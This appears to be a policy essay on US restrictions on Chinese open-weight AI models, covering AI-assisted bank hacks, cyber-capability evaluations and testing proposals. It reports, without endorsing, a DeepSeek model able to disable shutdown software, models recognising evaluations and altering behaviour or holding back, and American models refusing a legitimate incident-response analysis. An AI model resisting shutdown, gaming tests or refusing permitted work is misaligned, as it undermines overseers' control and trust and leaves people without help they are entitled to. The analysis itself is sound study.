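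The banks could have done more to protect themselves. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found security gaps in 130, including missing updates, unsupported systems and no monitoring at night. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people without special skills hack easily (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). If so, ordinary gaps like these become more dangerous, whichever country's model attackers use.

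State-backed attackers also mix American and Chinese models. The security company Deepwatch reports that, in a campaign against governments and companies in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, suspected Chinese state operators used DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands.

### How capable the open models are

Attackers gain more from open models as the models improve. CAISI measures this improvement by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The gap between them determines the model's chance of success. Being 400 points better multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. By this method, GLM-5.2's hacking skills in June 2026 roughly matched those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

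Kimi K3 was better still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and its overall estimate for K3 rests on 41 tasks from one benchmark. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Testers switched off those models' filters to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

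The two institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one out of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, so a real company with good security would be much harder to attack. However, many of the Korean firms did not have good security.

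*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. Persuading a bank to stop using K3 does not give defenders more time, but limiting Chinese developers' access to chips might.

### What defenders lose

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to SC Media, leading American models would not analyse the attack, which had involved more than 17,000 actions, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. The requests contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". With GLM-5.2, staff did in hours what would usually have taken days.

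GLM-5.2 was useful partly because of the permissiveness that CAISI criticised. Running it privately also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face advised others to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. A blanket ban on Chinese models would have ruled out GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

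Hugging Face distributes open models, so it benefits from the story, and it did not name the American model that refused. The episode is also better evidence about the filters on American products than about the need for a Chinese model. American developers could give known security teams versions with looser filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 for selected organisations, or an American open model could become good enough. Until one of these options is easily available, a small security team that gives up GLM-5.2 can't readily replace it.

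Customers who move from large hosts to small ones may also lose some protection, though less than one might think. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud company that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that the company has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, and leaves that to customers. Large hosts are probably better at protecting data, but their customers cannot assume that anyone has checked the weights.

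### Fewer tests and less contact

Outside testing matters especially for Chinese models because their developers publish few safety results. China Economic Review (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The developers may have tested other models privately.

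If fewer American companies use these models, fewer people will look for their faults or pay to have them found. Restrictions can also hinder official testers. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so the DeepSeek order presumably covers its computers, and CAISI may need an exception to keep running the weights on them. A researcher who finds a flaw in GLM might need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished technical details, because Zhipu is on the Entity List. Nobody has measured how much testing has been lost, and a campaign that made Chinese models notorious could also attract more testers. Kimi K3, released at the height of the dispute, was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from AISI.

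China has its own safety testers, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute. It has run safety tests since 2024 with an industry alliance that helps persuade developers to take part, according to the newsletter ChinAI. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). American agencies would benefit from comparing findings with these testers, which is harder if their government treats every Chinese laboratory as an adversary. But contact does not guarantee openness, since most of the 857 releases date from before the 2026 campaign.

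### Testing every model

The two proposals in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, both begin with testing but then differ. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, proposes that CAISI publish test results for Chinese models quickly and regularly, at a cost of about $60 million a year. The official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would then set voluntary standards for all models, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and political alignment. Cloud companies would adopt them first, and federal purchasing rules could later make them compulsory. As a last step, the Commerce Department could use its supply-chain rules against models or developers that posed proven risks.

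Publishing tests first would help companies even if no restriction followed, because a bank, for example, could see which models resist hijacking. But the article predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing, and it calls for chip controls and sanctions on developers regardless, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to improve its model to pass. The standard on political alignment would also give a court reason to think the government was objecting to the content of the models' answers.

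Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) instead proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before it can enter the American market. It notes that China already screens models before release, though for political content. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a fault. That would work for a hosted service, but once a developer has published the weights, regulators could only tell American companies to stop using them, and some copies would stay in use.

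Either proposal also needs tests that models can't recognise as tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports research finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed that it was being tested, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. Tests of what a model can do when pushed, such as the simulated network attack, are probably harder to game than tests of how politely it behaves, although a model could hold back in capability tests too.

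### Anthropic's position and its critics

On 27 July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company did not support banning open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that a ban "would not address my most serious national security concerns". He instead proposed tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

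Amodei also disputed an industry letter's claim that open models necessarily make AI safer. Anthropic had not signed the letter, though 179 companies had. Anthropic's published position gives biology as the main counterexample. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while producing vaccines and treatments would take years even in the best case. This argument is stronger than the one about hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them within days. Amodei wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

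Critics think Anthropic's position serves its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others feared regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that action on distillation would let officials ban Chinese models on unproven allegations while sparing American ones. It says companies should take complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but adds a caveat about how well funded the company is.

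The distillation proposal looks weakest in the case that prompted it. Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models, and researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. Because of the Commerce Department's June order, Fable 5 was on sale for less than three weeks in total before K3's release on 16 July. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models, but the official accusation would then have named the wrong model.

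Compulsory testing is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because it would apply to Anthropic's own models. The cost would be harder for small developers to bear, unless the government paid for the tests or set the threshold high enough to exclude small models. The rule would also have limited force abroad. If Moonshot refused to submit a model, American officials could stop American companies from hosting it but could not stop Moonshot from publishing it.

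### Rules for particular uses

Governments can also regulate how AI is used without restricting which model is used. A financial regulator could bar any AI agent that reads outside email from accessing payment systems, or require all AI-written code to pass a security review. These rules would address hijacking and insecure code in both American and Chinese models, and regulators would not have to find out whether a vendor's model was a renamed Qwen. They could reserve outright bans on foreign models for systems where a hidden backdoor would be catastrophic.

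*Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that the line between critical and ordinary uses is unstable, because a startup's code may end up with a defence contractor. This is a problem for a rule about which model a startup may use, but less of one for a rule that the contractor must check all the code it takes in, which it should do anyway.

Restrictions on one sector can also get in the way of security. South Korea requires financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, which limits their use of external AI services. The rules are meant to keep intruders out, but since June 2026 regulators have been discussing whether to relax them so that banks can use AI to find their own weaknesses. After the October attacks, the chairman of the Financial Services Commission told parliament that there was no choice but to use AI for defence. The commission also planned to make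 chief executives and boards more accountable for security. If the firms had installed their updates and monitored their networks at night, they would probably have protected more customers than any rule about DeepSeek could.
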